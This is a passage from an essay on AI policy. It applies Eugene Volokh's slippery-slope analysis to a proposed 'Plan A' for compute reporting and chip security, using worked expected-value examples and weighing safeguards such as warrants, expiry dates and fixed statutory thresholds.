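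*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* also disputes how much new power the plan gives governments, arguing that a US president can already take over an AI company under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls. But having a legal power differs from having equipment ready to use. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay argued that officials who want recorded conversations must now demand them from a company and give a reason, while Plan A would give them access through the hardware. If that is right, the plan would make surveillance easier even if it changed no privacy law.

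1a3orn thinks open-weight models are unlikely to stay legal for long whatever happens to Plan A, but sees no reason to stop defending them. If B is very likely even without A, then A adds little risk. But B would still be as harmful, and critics can try to make it less likely by opposing it directly.

### How the value of the plan divides them

Much of the dispute is about the value of A. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that he would side with the plan's detractors if he were sure AI was a normal technology. If he were sure superintelligence was coming in 2030, he would be closer to its supporters, though he considers every option naive. He is sure of neither. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, agrees that people who don't should oppose the plan.

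Suppose, again only for illustration, that Plan A has a value of 500 units if superintelligence is coming soon and −20 if it isn't, and that the slope subtracts 10 either way. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of coming soon will value the plan at 0.1 × 500 − 0.9 × 20, or 32, before counting the slope, and should accept it. At 5% the plan is worth 6, which is less than the slope subtracts, so the person should reject it. At 2% it is worth about −10, and the person should reject it even if there is no slope. People who agree about the slope could therefore still disagree about the plan because they disagree about how likely superintelligence is to come soon.

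### When a good rule fails for lack of trust

A rule that most people consider good can fail because some of them fear what will follow. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. Suppose 60% of voters like a reporting duty, but a quarter of those supporters vote against it because they think it will lead to licensing. Support falls to 45% and the duty fails. If its sponsors could credibly rule out licensing, it would pass, and those who fear licensing would be better off too.

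Sponsors can promise not to go further, but a later legislature can ignore the promise. Voters who cannot study every bill may therefore judge a bill by its sponsors. Volokh thinks it can be sensible to presume against a modest proposal from people who also want radical ones, unless the proposal is clearly very good. For example, voters who oppose licences for operating AI chips have some reason to distrust the Chip Security Act because one of its cosponsors, Bill Foster, also wants those licences. This shortcut saves voters time, but it can defeat a good rule because of who supports it.

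A constitutional right that blocks B is harder to ignore than a promise. For example, a firm rule that officials need a warrant to read people's conversations with AI systems could make compute reporting easier to accept. But rights can have side effects. Reason notes that recognising a right to own guns might gradually persuade judges or voters that registration is wrong too.

Courts can also create a slippery slope by demanding equal treatment. If a legislature licensed one type of developer, a court might require it to treat similar developers the same way. Volokh argues that this is less likely when courts defer to the legislature's distinctions, so legislators can adopt a narrow rule with less fear that a judge will widen it.

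Buterin proposed a bargain in which sceptics and worried people agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an extreme pandemic. Both sides could accept because each expects its own forecast to be right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, since people have repeatedly rushed past what they once called red lines. In this case, the people who want stronger action later are the ones who cannot trust the promise.

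### Expiry dates, fixed scope and votes

Legislators can also write limits into A. Suppose A has a value of 10 units but would raise the probability of B from 2% to 10%, adding 16 units of expected harm, so it fails by 6 units. Limits that cut the 10% to 4% would reduce the added harm to 4 units. A would then pass by 4 units, even if the limits also reduced its value to 8.

An expiry date means supporters must win the argument again to keep the rule, and it reduces the chance that A's staff and equipment will still be in place when someone proposes B. It achieves little if renewal is routine, as with FinCEN's temporary orders on cash transactions near the border. A conditional expiry can fail too. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay feared that Plan A would become permanent because companies would have to explain why their work was safe, and opponents would never be satisfied. Records also remain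 after a rule ends unless the law requires officials to delete them.

Writing the threshold and permitted uses into the statute stops an agency from widening the rule on its own. Cheaper computing can still bring more developers above the threshold, so the statute may also need to raise it automatically. Officials can also reinterpret unchanged wording, as BIS did when it announced that its 2023 chip limits already covered some rentals.

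Requiring a legislative vote makes each extension more visible and gives opponents time to organise. This works best against a series of small changes that few people would otherwise notice. It protects much less after a disaster, when a majority may want B immediately, as happened with New Zealand's gun ban.
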